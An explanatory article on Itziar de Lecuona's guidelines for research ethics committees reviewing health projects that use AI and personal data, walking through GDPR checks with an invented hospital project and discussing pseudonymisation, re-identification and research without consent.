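# Itziar de Lecuona's guidelines for reviewing health research that uses emerging technologies and personal data

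## What the guidelines are and why they were written

The guidelines are recommendations for reviewing health research that applies artificial intelligence, big data, health apps and similar technologies to personal data. The Bioethics and Law Observatory, a University of Barcelona research centre that holds a UNESCO chair in bioethics, published them in November 2020 as Itziar de Lecuona's *Pautes per avaluar projectes de recerca i innovació en salut*, a single volume in Catalan, Spanish and English. Their main readers are members of research ethics committees, which decide whether health research projects in Spain may start. The guidelines are not binding, and any force they have comes from the law behind them, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU Regulation 2016/679, which has applied since May 2018.

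### What a research ethics committee does

A research ethics committee is a multidisciplinary group with a legal duty to judge research on human beings. Any project that involves people, their personal data or their biological samples needs the committee's favourable opinion before it begins, in both public and private centres. (The English version of the guidelines is garbled here and seems to place the opinion after the research, but the Catalan is clear.) Some centres have their own committee and others use an existing one, but every committee must be accredited, in Spain by the regional health departments. Members assess a project's scientific soundness and social value, and weigh both against the risks to participants, who often gain nothing from it themselves.

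Research ethics committees began by reviewing drug trials, and the preamble to Spain's Royal Decree 1090/2015 (BOE, 2015) describes them as guarantors of the ethical and scientific quality of such trials. They later took on other kinds of research, for which the rules are less detailed. In a call for papers on university committees, the Bioethics and Law Observatory complains that nothing as clear as the law on drug trials governs that area.

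The danger in a drug trial is to the participant's body, but when a project trains an algorithm on hospital records, the danger is that the information leaks or is used against the participant, who may not even know the project exists. Ethics committees now receive many projects of this kind, along with projects that use apps, wearable sensors, biometrics and virtual reality. They also receive proposals that are not research. De Lecuona (2020), in *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial*, an article she wrote alongside the guidelines, describes companies approaching large hospitals to get ethical endorsement for their algorithms from committees that the law set up to assess research, not innovation.

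### The legal terms

Suppose a hospital wants to train an algorithm on its medical records to predict which patients will develop a complication. The records are personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, IP addresses, phone locations, and details that identify a person only when combined. Health data also get extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR as one of its "special categories", which include genetic and biometric data and data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership and sex life.

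The hospital decides why and how to process the records, which makes it the data controller. It is responsible for the processing and must be able to prove that it follows the rules.

If the hospital replaces the names with codes and keeps the key separate and protected, the data are pseudonymised. They remain personal data, so the GDPR still applies. If nobody can link the records to a person any longer, the data are anonymised and the GDPR does not apply. A project that uses anonymised data is therefore exempt from most of the duties described here, but the central claim of the guidelines is that nobody can now guarantee that data will stay anonymous.

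The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment ("impact assessment") before any high-risk processing, to study what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to prevent it. A data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires many institutions to appoint, gives independent advice on the assessment. In Spain, the 17th additional provision of the data protection statute, the *Ley Orgánica 3/2018, de 5 de diciembre, de Protección de Datos Personales*, also requires a prior report from a research ethics committee for health research on pseudonymised data. A committee that handles such research must include a data protection officer or someone with enough knowledge of the GDPR.

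### Who wrote them

De Lecuona is a jurist who teaches in the university's medical faculty. She became deputy director of the Bioethics and Law Observatory in 2014 and later its director. She also sat on the research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona from 2012 to 2020, so she had reviewed projects of the kind she writes about.

De Lecuona wrote the guidelines and coordinated contributions from the Observatory's Opinion Group, a panel that has issued position papers on disputed questions in bioethics since 1996. The guidelines list 36 people who took part, including her. Many are doctors and lawyers. Six, including de Lecuona, had served on the Hospital Clínic's committee, one of them as its president. Robert Rubió ran the data protection office for the Catalan health system's technology foundation, and Ramon López de Mántaras is a research professor at the artificial intelligence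 institute of Spain's national research council. The group also includes a data scientist and a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decisions. The guidelines are based on the panel's experience and a reading of the law. They contain no survey of committees and no count of the projects that committees approved or refused.

Two projects of the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme supported the edition. MICROB-PREDICT looks for signs in the body's microbes that predict when liver cirrhosis will worsen, and DECISION looks for combinations of treatments for patients whose cirrhosis has already worsened. De Lecuona leads the ethics work in both, according to the Bioethics and Law Observatory's profile page, *Itziar de Lecuona*. This probably explains why several liver specialists appear in the group. The copyright page has a disclaimer that the document gives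 only its authors' opinion. The funding matters mostly because it shows that she was writing from inside large medical research projects that need a lot of data, and had no interest in stopping such research.

### From a Catalan data project to the pandemic

The argument dates from before the pandemic. In January 2015 the Opinion Group, whose members included de Lecuona, published Llàcer, Casado and Buisan's *Document sobre bioètica i Big Data de salut* (2015). The document responded to VISC+, a plan by the Catalan government's health information agency to "add value" to the region's health data by reusing them. The sources were to include the shared medical record of patients in the public system. A contracted company would pay for supposedly anonymised records, help to verify the anonymisation, and pass the data on to final users. The group thought the name, which means "to live more" in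 Catalan, was misleading because patients might think the project was purely beneficial.

The group accepted research on patient records. It recognised that the law already allowed the use of such data for care, epidemiology, research and teaching, and it was willing to waive consent for several kinds of public health study. It objected to a scheme that treated those purposes and private commercial ones alike, on the authority of a mere government ruling, and that relied on anonymisation to make this lawful. It wanted express consent for private uses and wanted public bodies to do any anonymising themselves.

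De Lecuona then applied the argument to committees. In a chapter of *De la solidaridad al mercado* (2016), she warned that bioethics would end up helping markets if it kept applying old patterns to new problems. Her three-page article *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales* (2018) appeared online in the public health journal *Gaceta Sanitaria* in the month the GDPR began to apply. It is a short version of the guidelines, in which she argues that committees should stop treating consent and anonymisation as sufficient, bring in data scientists, examine the impact assessment, and find out who will handle the data.

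The 2018 article is stricter about outsourcing than the guidelines that followed. De Lecuona knew that research teams would hand much of their data processing to outside firms, but she held that they should not outsource the supercomputing and cloud storage that big-data research needs. She also told committees to insist that any linking of medical records with other databases happen within the health institution's perimeter. In the guidelines, she no longer makes that demand. A committee should check whether a project uses cloud services and on what terms. If an institution has no data protection system of its own, the controller may obtain the protection from third parties, provided it shows the committee the contracts. De Lecuona now asks the legislator for public infrastructure instead.

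De Lecuona does not comment on the change. The most likely reason is that a committee enforcing the 2018 rule would have had to reject many projects because there was nowhere else to run them. Her 2020 article calls it alarming that public health systems have no clouds of their own, and notes that large technology companies own most of the software and cloud services used in biomedicine. The guidelines now support a committee that demands to see the contract, but give little support for refusing a project merely because it uses an outside cloud.

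During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals and research centres produced many proposals for algorithms to predict infection or complications from medical records, symptom surveys by app, and hackathons, in which teams compete to build something in a few days. Committees had to respond quickly, often with no earlier case to go by and no member who understood the technology. De Lecuona thinks the pandemic exposed weaknesses that already existed. In the article, she also warns against the common mistake of thinking that no law covers a new technology. The GDPR covers these technologies, which is why so many of the checks in the guidelines are for compliance with GDPR duties.

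### What the document contains and what it assumes

Each language version in the volume runs to about twenty pages and has four parts. The first, a presentation, explains the role of committees and the purpose of the text. The second, "The state of the question", describes the digital economy around health data. The third is a 17-point declaration that mixes definitions from data protection law with political claims. The fourth contains the recommendations, with eight checks on projects, two items on the committees' own make-up and duties, three recommendations to research centres, and ten to the legislator.

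A committee member could use the eight checks without accepting the politics behind them, but the politics explain their suspicious tone. The stated aim is to prevent opportunists from opening "personal data markets disguised as research and innovation". A project on health data generally needs partners from outside medicine. The lead researcher wants the answer to a medical question, while the partner may want the dataset for what it reveals about people and what it can predict. De Lecuona, thinking of banks, phone companies and the food industry, pointed out in 2018 that data useless to the researcher can be exactly what the sponsor wants. If the committee does not notice, its approval and the hospital's reputation lend legitimacy to a transfer of data that patients might never have accepted if it had been presented as a sale.

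De Lecuona names no approved project that turned out to be a market in disguise, and how often this happens is unknown. In the 2020 article she writes of "possible" markets, and her examples are related cases. One is a 300-million-dollar deal in 2018 between the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and the consumer genetics firm 23andMe, which was openly commercial. Another is companies that ask biobanks for a monopoly on human samples in return for publications in prestigious journals. VISC+ comes closer, but it was a government programme and was not secret. The market argument is a good reason to ask who gets the data and what they want with them, but it is not evidence against any particular project.

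A second premise is that Europe depends too heavily on American technology companies (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) because it lacks public systems for storing and sharing data. A hospital committee can do little to reduce this dependence.

The third premise is that no interest of science, technology or society may override the individual's interests. It comes from Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which puts the human being above the *sole* interest of society or science. The premise omits "sole", so it seems to rule out placing any burden on an individual for a collective benefit. De Lecuona does not hold that view, since another point of the declaration allows proportionate limits on people's rights for reasons of public health, as long as the limits do not annul those rights.

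The English text calls people the "owners" of their data throughout. This is partly due to the translation, since the usual Catalan word is *titulars*, the holders of a right. But the English text also states that personal data "are the property of their owners", and the 2015 document had already said that the data in the shared medical record belong to the patients. The GDPR gives people rights over data about them, such as access, correction and, within limits, erasure, but it does not describe the data as their property. The Spanish statute opens by calling data protection a fundamental right under the constitution. The property language undermines the guidelines' aim of preventing a trade in personal data, because owners can sell what they own. Owners can also normally refuse any use of their property, whereas the law lets some research go ahead without consent. Committees should therefore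 read "owner" in the guidelines as "the person the data are about".

### The harm of not using the data

By the same ethics that motivate this suspicion, a committee also does harm if it blocks or delays a study of hospital records that could show which patients are about to deteriorate or which drug is hurting people. This harm is easy to overlook because patients who die for lack of a prediction never learn that one was possible, whereas a data leak has identifiable victims and someone to blame. A cautious committee will therefore tend to err towards blocking or delaying studies, and in a pandemic the harm from that error grows every week.

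In a report of 28 April 2020, Spain's national bioethics committee affirmed that the secondary use of health data, meaning their use for a purpose other than the original one, was opportune and lawful for certain ends (Comité de Bioética de España, *Informe EEDS*, 2025).

De Lecuona accepts much of this. She writes in the 2020 article that it would be "maleficent" to leave these technologies and personal data unused when they could benefit people and society, especially in a pandemic. She rejects the choice between safety and data protection as false and asks for rights and interests to be weighed. According to the declaration, stored health data are unconnected and poorly pseudonymised, which holds science back. So she thinks that honest researchers get too little access to health data and that others get too much.

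The guidelines list social value among the things that justify research, but none of the eight project checks in the practical part requires a committee to ask what patients could lose if it rejects a project. Members who work through the list will have to add that question themselves.

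## Reviewing a project step by step

The guidelines contain eight recommendations on projects, lettered a to h. Each is something for the committee to check or a document to request from the project leader. If the committee gets a poor answer, it can withhold its favourable opinion until it gets a better answer.

The recommendations cite very little law. They give GDPR article numbers only in a footnote, which quotes article 5, on the principles of data protection, including its reference to article 89(1), on research. De Lecuona's *Review of biomedical research and innovation that uses emergent technologies* (2021), in the law journal *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano*, gives the legal reasoning. It derives what a committee must check from the principles, rights and guarantees in the GDPR. This reasoning matters in a dispute because the guidelines are not binding.

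Two guides are handier for looking up the article numbers. The Catalan health department's *Guia d'avaluació dels aspectes derivats de la normativa de Protecció de Dades* (2020) was written for committees. Data protection officers from seven universities wrote the *Guía sobre la protección de datos en los proyectos de investigación* (2024) for Crue, the association of Spanish universities.

### Questions, not a form

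The guidelines are a list of recommendations with accompanying questions. They have no scores or checkboxes, and de Lecuona does not specify which failures are serious enough to stop a project. The Catalan guide, which she cites and which came out four months earlier, is much more like a form. It has a table of items that every research protocol should contain, and each centre can adapt it.

De Lecuona worries about companies that want patient data for their own ends. Such a company can supply every document listed on a form. Open questions help because a committee member who has to ask what the company will do with the data is more likely to notice its aims.

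A shared list of questions may "homogenize the issues" that committees examine, as de Lecuona wants, but two committees can still ask the same question and accept different answers. This can delay a study in several hospitals or subject it to contradictory demands. JANE2 (2026), a European group working on the large-scale molecular analysis of cancer, complained to the EU's data protection board that researchers, ethics committees and authorities face differing interpretations of basic GDPR concepts, including pseudonymisation. The group has an interest in easier access to data, but the complaint is plausible. A committee would do well to use the Catalan table to check whether a file is complete, and the guidelines to question its contents.

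### An invented project

The following illustrative project draws on cases that de Lecuona describes. A public hospital wants to train a model that predicts which patients with a respiratory infection will develop complications. It will use the medical records of 40,000 past patients. It will also ask 2,000 new patients to report their symptoms daily through an app, which an outside company runs and hosts free of charge. According to the protocol, all data "will be anonymised".

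### a) Data protection principles

Article 5 requires the controller to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and only as far as those purposes require. The data must be accurate, secure, and kept no longer than necessary. The controller must be able to prove that it meets these requirements. Article 25 adds that data protection must be part of the project's design, and that by default the project must use the least data, store it for the shortest time and allow the narrowest access.

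De Lecuona turns these principles into specific details to look up in the project file. The committee checks whether the consent process meets the legal requirements, whether the data will be coded, pseudonymised or anonymised, and how the hospital will store them. It also checks whether third parties will receive the data, whether the data will leave the EU, and what terms apply to the project's use of cloud services.

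The hospital does not break the purpose principle merely by reusing treatment records for research, because the GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2020), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts this presumption among the law's concessions to research.

Data minimisation is the harder test. The hospital in the example asks for complete records because a model may find unexpected patterns. Researchers often cannot know in advance which variables will predict a complication, but this argument would justify collecting anything. Crue advises leaving out any item whose need is in doubt, which is too strict for exploratory work. A reasonable committee would ask for a list of variables, with a reason for each group, and let the hospital request more later.

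Articles 44 to 50 apply when data leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The hospital then needs a recognised safeguard, such as a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. The Catalan health department reminds reviewers of a further Spanish rule for public bodies. A 2019 decree-law requires systems that hold data on users of the national health system to be located in the EU, and forbids transfers to other countries unless the Commission has found their protection adequate or Spain's international obligations require the transfer. The department leaves reviewers to judge whether this rule applies to a given project. If told only that "the data will be in the cloud", the committee should therefore ask which country the servers are in and who can access them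 from elsewhere.

### b) Non-identification

The committee must verify the techniques that will keep researchers from knowing whose data they have. De Lecuona reports that protocols and consent leaflets often mistakenly promise anonymised data when the planned processing will only pseudonymise it. The invented project makes this mistake. The hospital has to link each patient's app reports to the right medical record, so somebody must keep a key.

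Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation, and the 17th additional provision sets conditions for using pseudonymised health data in research without consent. The people who pseudonymise the data and keep the key must be technically and functionally separate from the research team. The researchers must expressly commit to confidentiality and to not re-identifying anyone, and specific measures must be in place to prevent re-identification and outside access. Without this separation, the Catalan health department calls the data coded rather than pseudonymised, and the project cannot rely on the provision.

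A project fails the test if its lead researcher keeps the key in a spreadsheet. The committee can require the hospital to give the key to a department outside the project and to explain who assigns the codes and how. The committee should also ask about doctors' free-text notes, which may contain names that haven't been replaced with codes. Members will usually need an expert to judge the answers.

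### c) Contracts with outside services

An institution without its own data protection system must show the committee a contract that provides one. De Lecuona cites the use of free online survey services to collect personal data as a recurring example of malpractice. These services make money from the data by default and don't protect privacy unless the institution contracts a specific service for that. She considers this practice a breach of scientific integrity as well as a legal problem.

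The legal basis is article 28, which covers processors. These are outsiders who handle personal data on the controller's behalf, such as cloud hosts and firms that transcribe interviews. The contract must require the processor to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it at the end. Crue recommends using tools that the institution has already contracted, and consulting the data protection officer and the head of security before using anything else. This is probably the easiest fix on the list, because a researcher with a free survey account can often move the survey to a licensed service within days.

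The free app in the example raises the same suspicion as a free survey tool. The hospital submits the company's standard terms of use, which allow the company to use symptom reports "to improve its services", a right that a processor does not have. The committee should refuse these terms, ask for a signed article 28 contract without that clause, and ask what the company gains from giving its app away.

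### d) The impact assessment

The committee must demand and review the impact assessment, which article 35 requires when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. De Lecuona's examples include health, genetic and biometric data, profiling and automated decisions, but the rule is more complicated than these examples suggest. The Spanish authorities consider an assessment probably necessary when a project meets two of the eleven criteria on their list, which Crue reproduces.

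Almost any study of patients' health data meets two of the criteria, because health data are sensitive and patients count as vulnerable people. The invented project meets at least five, since it also evaluates individuals, works on a large scale and uses new technology. If a hospital thinks it can do without an assessment in such a case, it has to document why and include the data protection officer's opinion.

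According to the Catalan health department, the committee checks that the assessment exists and that it shows no breach of the GDPR. The committee does not carry out the assessment itself. One assessment can cover several similar projects, but a project that evaluates an algorithm or uses an app may need its own. In Spain, the assessment must also specifically address the risk of re-identification.

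In the example, the hospital submits last year's impact assessment of its medical records system. That assessment covers neither the app nor the model, so the committee should ask for a new one, even though the old one would be enough to tick an "impact assessment" box on a form.

A good assessment also considers whether the project needs its method. In *Evaluaciones de Impacto en proyectos de investigación con IA*, a talk to ethics committees, the data protection officer of the Andalusian public health system derives this from article 35(7)(b), on necessity and proportionality (Díaz García, 2022). The controller should ask whether another solution would do the same job acceptably well with less risk. For the hospital, this means comparing the model with a simple risk score based on age, oxygen level and a few blood tests. If the score predicts complications almost as well, the case for using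 40,000 complete records is weak. If the model is clearly better, the committee should give its benefit to patients real weight against the risks.

De Lecuona insists that the assessment is ongoing. It should produce an action plan to address the risks, which the hospital reviews periodically and updates when the processing changes. The committee should therefore check that the plan includes named people and dates. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority under article 36 before processing the data.

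In 2020 the Observatory and the Catalan health system's technology foundation were developing a method for assessing health projects. Crue listed it among the available tools in 2024, so a hospital now doesn't need to develop its own.

### e) The data management plan

A data management plan describes how a project obtains, generates and processes data, and what happens to the data afterwards. Research funders require the plan, and de Lecuona cites the Horizon 2020 guidance. No article of the GDPR requires a document of this name. She links the plan to the risk analysis and security measures that Articles 24 and 32 of the GDPR require of every project, including those that need no impact assessment.

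The University of Barcelona's bioethics committee tells applicants to include the plan with their application if their project or thesis requires data processing (CBUB, 2023).

The plan should also explain how others will be able to find, access, combine and reuse the data. This can conflict with confidentiality. The invented hospital promises to publish "the full dataset" in an open repository, as good scientific practice. For detailed medical records this is reckless, even with the names removed. The hospital could instead publish its code and a description of the variables, and let other researchers apply for supervised access to the records. Forbidding all sharing would also do harm, because nobody outside the hospital could then check the model.

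The other common weakness is the plan for the data after the project ends. "The data will be kept for future research" doesn't specify the storage period, the purpose or the person responsible. The GDPR allows longer storage for research, but the hospital has to justify it. The committee should also ask what the company will do with its copy of the data, and when.

### f) Participants' rights

Participants must be told what rights they have and how to use them. De Lecuona lists the rights to information, access, rectification, erasure, restriction of processing and portability, the right not to be subject to an automated decision, and the right to withdraw consent. Most of these are in articles 13 to 22 of the GDPR. She omits the right to object, which is in article 21.

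People's rights depend on the legal basis for processing their data, so the hospital should write separate information sheets for the app users and the past patients instead of giving everyone the full list. The app users consent, so they can withdraw and can take the data they provided to another service. The hospital wants to use the records of the 40,000 past patients without consent. These patients have no consent to withdraw and no right to portability, but they can object. Crue also notes that Spanish law allows exceptions to the rights of access, rectification, restriction and objection in health research, for instance when people apply directly to researchers who hold only pseudonymised data. The hospital must normally inform the past patients before the project starts. The law exempts it if this would take disproportionate effort, as it might if the hospital lacked contact details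 for many of them, but it must then protect their rights in other ways.

Article 22, on automated decisions, applies only if a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Researchers make no such decision when they only compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients. That changes if the hospital uses the model to choose who gets an intensive care bed. A protocol that states only that "a doctor will supervise" is then too vague. According to Díaz García, the supervisor must be competent and authorised to change the decision, and the intervention must be more than symbolic. The committee should ask what the doctor will see and how the doctor can overrule the model.

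De Lecuona also writes that when a person withdraws, their information must be deleted from the corresponding database. The law does not always require this. Article 17(1)(b) gives people a right to erasure when they withdraw consent and the controller has no other legal ground for the processing. But article 17(3)(d) makes an exception for scientific research, with the safeguards of article 89(1), where erasure would probably make the research's objectives impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. Under article 7(3), withdrawal also does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

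The exception is fairly narrow. If one of the 2,000 app users withdraws before training begins, the loss to the study is negligible and the hospital should delete that person's data. The argument for keeping the data is much stronger if the study has 30 patients who share a rare disease, or if other scientists need to check a finished analysis. The hospital has to justify keeping the data, and inconvenience is not a sufficient reason.

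Deleting data from a database also does not change a model already trained on them. This may matter because Díaz García lists attacks that recover personal data from a model among the threats to AI systems. De Lecuona's recommendation does not cover this case. Retraining the model after every withdrawal would protect people most fully, but it would often cost too much for the risk involved.

A committee may still ask for deletion in every case on ethical grounds, as long as it recognizes that this exceeds what the GDPR requires and considers what the study would lose. A cut-off date is a better solution for the invented project. Anyone who withdraws before the hospital finalizes the training data has all their data deleted. After that date, the hospital collects nothing more from the person and keeps what it has already used only if it can show that the exception applies. The hospital should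 explain this in plain words in the information sheet before anyone signs.

### g) The data controller

The protocol and the consent leaflet must identify the data controller explicitly and in detail. De Lecuona wants the committee to work with the institution's legal services on this and to review the agreements on processing, transfers and shared responsibility.

In the example, the leaflet names the lead researcher and gives a personal email address. But the controller is the hospital, which will still be there after the researcher changes jobs. The leaflet should name the hospital, explain how to exercise the rights, and give its data protection officer's contact details.

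The company is a processor if it only follows the hospital's instructions. If it uses the symptom reports to improve its own products, it is deciding on a purpose and becomes a controller for that use. Calling the company a processor in the contract does not settle its role if the company's terms let it use the data for itself. Two institutions that decide on purposes and means together are joint controllers under article 26, and they need an agreement that divides their duties. Crue gives the example of universities that design a survey together and choose the tool for it.

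### h) Privacy policies and legal warnings

The project report should include the privacy policies and legal warnings so that the committee can see what participants will read. Articles 12 to 14 require clear information, and de Lecuona tells committees to check that it does not mislead people or create false expectations.

A link to the company's website is a poor answer, because the company can change the page after approval. In the invented project, the hospital promises in its leaflet that only the research team will use the data, but the app's policy allows sharing with "commercial partners". The committee should ask for a policy specific to the study, attached as a dated document, and for notice of any change.

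De Lecuona adds a check on the use of the institution's brand, which has little to do with the GDPR. The company plans to put the hospital's logo on the app and advertise it as "clinically validated". Patients would trust the app because they trust the hospital, but the study has not yet validated it. The committee can ask for a written limit on the use of the hospital's name.

### What the committee sends back

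The committee has no good reason to reject this project. Most of the defects are in the app, and the hospital could submit the study of past records separately and begin it while it negotiates with the company. For the project as a whole, the committee would return these questions:

1. Which variables do you need from the medical records, and why?
2. Who will hold the key that links the codes to patients, and is that person outside the research team? Please replace "anonymised" with "pseudonymised" throughout.
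3. In which country will the company store the data, and can anyone outside the European Economic Area access them?
4. Can you send a signed contract that forbids the company to use the data for its own purposes? What does the company gain from the project?
5. Where is the impact assessment for the app and the model, and does it compare the model with a simpler risk score?
6. What will you publish, how long will you keep the rest, and when will the company delete its copy?
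7. How will you inform past patients, and how can they object?
8. Until what date can app users have their data deleted, and what justifies keeping any data after it?
9. Will anyone use the predictions to treat patients during the study? If so, who can overrule them?
10. Can you name the hospital as controller in the leaflet, and add its data protection officer's contact details?
11. Can you attach a privacy policy for this study that agrees with the leaflet, and the terms on which the company may use the hospital's name?
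12. How many patients develop these complications each year, and what could they lose if the study starts late?

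## Can a committee rely on anonymity and consent?

The invented hospital promised that all data "will be anonymised", and the committee told it to write "pseudonymised" instead. This correction reflects the guidelines' central argument, which de Lecuona first made in her 2018 article. Information about each person is now held in many databases, and anyone who combines them may be able to identify the person behind each record. De Lecuona writes that "it is no longer possible to guarantee anonymity" and concludes that the usual consent procedures are obsolete, because they presume that the data are anonymous and will remain so.

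The argument holds for detailed patient records, which most projects that train a model need, but not for all data. The law also does not require a guarantee.

### How a birthday and a postcode identify someone

De Lecuona's evidence is one American study, Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Sweeney, a computer scientist, calculated from the 1990 census that sex, date of birth and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle redid the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 63%, which is still most of the population. De Lecuona gives no number, only "a very high percentage of success", which fits 87% better than 63%.

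Suppose, for example, that 20,000 people live in a postcode, spread evenly over 80 birth years. There are 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. The chance that none of the other 19,999 residents shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^19,999, or about 71%. If the hospital replaces the birth date with the birth year, only 2 × 80 = 160 combinations remain, and about 125 people share each one.

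The result depends heavily on the area's population. In a postcode of 2,000 people, about 97% are unique by sex and full birth date, and only 12 or 13 people share each combination of sex and birth year. Real populations are uneven, so a 98-year-old woman may stand out anywhere.

To put a name to a unique record, someone needs a second source that contains both the name and the same details. Sweeney had bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, matched it to hospital data that a state agency had released without names, and found the records of the state's governor. An employer or a relative doesn't need a list, because they already know the patient's birthday and address.

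Medical records also contain many more than three details. The birth year may leave 125 candidates, but perhaps only one of them entered hospital with pneumonia on 14 March. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. So the invented hospital could remove names and birth dates from its 40,000 complete records without making them anonymous.

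A single table of complications by ten-year age group poses a negligible risk of identifying patients if the hospital leaves out groups with only a few patients, because there is no individual record to match with other data. Somebody could occasionally work out individual records by combining many overlapping tables.

De Lecuona advises committees to avoid the word "anonymization" in general because it creates "a false sense of security". This is good advice for patient records, but applying it to all data could discourage hospitals from using the safest kind, data that no longer identify anyone. Article 89(1) of the GDPR requires researchers to use such data whenever they would serve the purpose. A committee should therefore ask whether counts or broad groups would answer the research question. They might be enough for a study of how complications vary by age and district, but not for training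 a model to predict complications in individual patients.

### Coded, pseudonymised and anonymised data

Researchers often use the three terms loosely. The differences depend on who could reconnect a record to a person.

| | Who can identify the patient? | Does the GDPR apply? | Can the hospital use the data for research without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | The research team, which has access to the key | Yes | Not under the Spanish rule for pseudonymised data |
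| Pseudonymised | A keyholder outside the research team | Yes, for the hospital | Yes, with a legal basis and the safeguards in the 17th additional provision |
| Anonymised | Nobody, by any means reasonably likely to be used | No | Yes, the GDPR does not require consent |

De Lecuona reports that researchers commonly promise anonymised data when they will only pseudonymise them. This mistake is easy to make in good faith, because the researcher sees codes instead of names and the data look anonymous. Spanish law may encourage the confusion. Article 16.3 of Law 41/2002, on patients' records, requires researchers to keep identity separate from clinical data so that "anonymity" is assured as a general rule. A doctor who learned that rule could well call any file without names anonymous.

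A hospital that mistakenly believes its data are anonymous may skip the impact assessment and tell patients who want to withdraw that it cannot find their records. It may also overlook that the 17th additional provision lets it re-identify people at the source if the research reveals a real and specific danger to their health, or if their proper care requires it. The hospital could not warn them if it had destroyed the key.

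### What the law counts as anonymous

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data are personal if someone could identify the person they concern by means "reasonably likely" to be used. What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time, available technology and technological developments. Spanish guidance takes the same approach. *Preguntas y respuestas sobre la regulación del tratamiento de datos personales* (Nicolás Jiménez, Cal Purriños and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the ethics committee of Spain's Carlos III Health Institute, counts data as anonymised if reconnecting them to a person would take disproportionate time, money and work.

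De Lecuona is therefore right that nobody can guarantee anonymity, but a small theoretical risk of identification does not make data legally personal. Her point about the future is stronger. Better software or a newly published database can make it easy to identify people when this once took disproportionate effort, and a hospital cannot then take back "anonymous" records it has released to the public.

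Since de Lecuona wrote her guidelines, the EU's highest court has clarified that the same data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The agency sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the agency could link to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor considered the comments personal data for Deloitte too, and found that the agency should have told the commenters about the transfer.

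In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The data remain personal for the Board, which has the key. They may not be personal for Deloitte, which received the coded comments, if Deloitte cannot undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in another way, such as by checking the comments against other data. If a recipient passes the data on to someone who can identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets its definitions as it does the GDPR's.

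Suppose the invented hospital sends coded blood results to a university. The results are personal data for the hospital, and every check in the guidelines still applies. They may be anonymous for the university, but they are probably personal for the app company, which may also hold patients' phone numbers and locations. These differences do not excuse the hospital from telling patients about a transfer. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. A leaflet for new patients should therefore name the university or the type of recipient.

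The judgment conflicts with de Lecuona's general claim, because the Court accepted that data can be anonymous for some recipients. But a committee mostly reviews the hospital's project, and the hospital usually keeps the key. The Court's concern about cross-checking is the same as hers about combined databases. The committee should ask what other data each recipient has.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 that would replace a 2014 opinion. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows the Court's approach, in which anonymity depends on who holds the data and what that party can realistically do with them. Inside Privacy (2026), in a post of the same title, still considers the EDPB cautious about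 anonymisation. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that includes a new definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. This conflicts with the Court's case law, under which passing data to someone who can identify people makes the data personal for the sender as well. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against the new definition in a joint opinion of February 2026.

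The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can change the wording. Committees should apply the definition in force on the day of the review. The Commission's version would make little difference to a hospital that keeps the key, but it could free some companies that receive the hospital's records from GDPR duties. That would make the committee's questions about recipients more important.

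### Research without consent

Soon after Spain adopted the 17th additional provision, a health centre asked the Catalan data protection authority whether it needed patients' consent for a project that uses pseudonymised records. Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades' *Dictamen en relació amb la consulta d’un centre sanitari sobre la necessitat* (2019) concludes that consent is not indispensable if the hospital has another legal basis and applies the safeguards.

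The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform official functions, so a public hospital will normally use the public-interest basis. The hospital also needs an exception to the general ban on processing health data. Article 9(2)(j) provides one for scientific research under national or EU law that protects people's rights. In Spain, the 17th additional provision serves as that law.

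The provision requires a separate keyholder, commitments from the researchers, security measures and a prior report from the committee. It also requires the research to follow quality standards and, where relevant, international guidelines on good clinical practice.

Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues suggest how to keep the key separate. The data plan should name who assigns the codes, who keeps the key and who does the research. If one person has more than one of these roles, the team must justify it. Codes should not come from a name, identity number or medical record number, and the system should log every access to the key.

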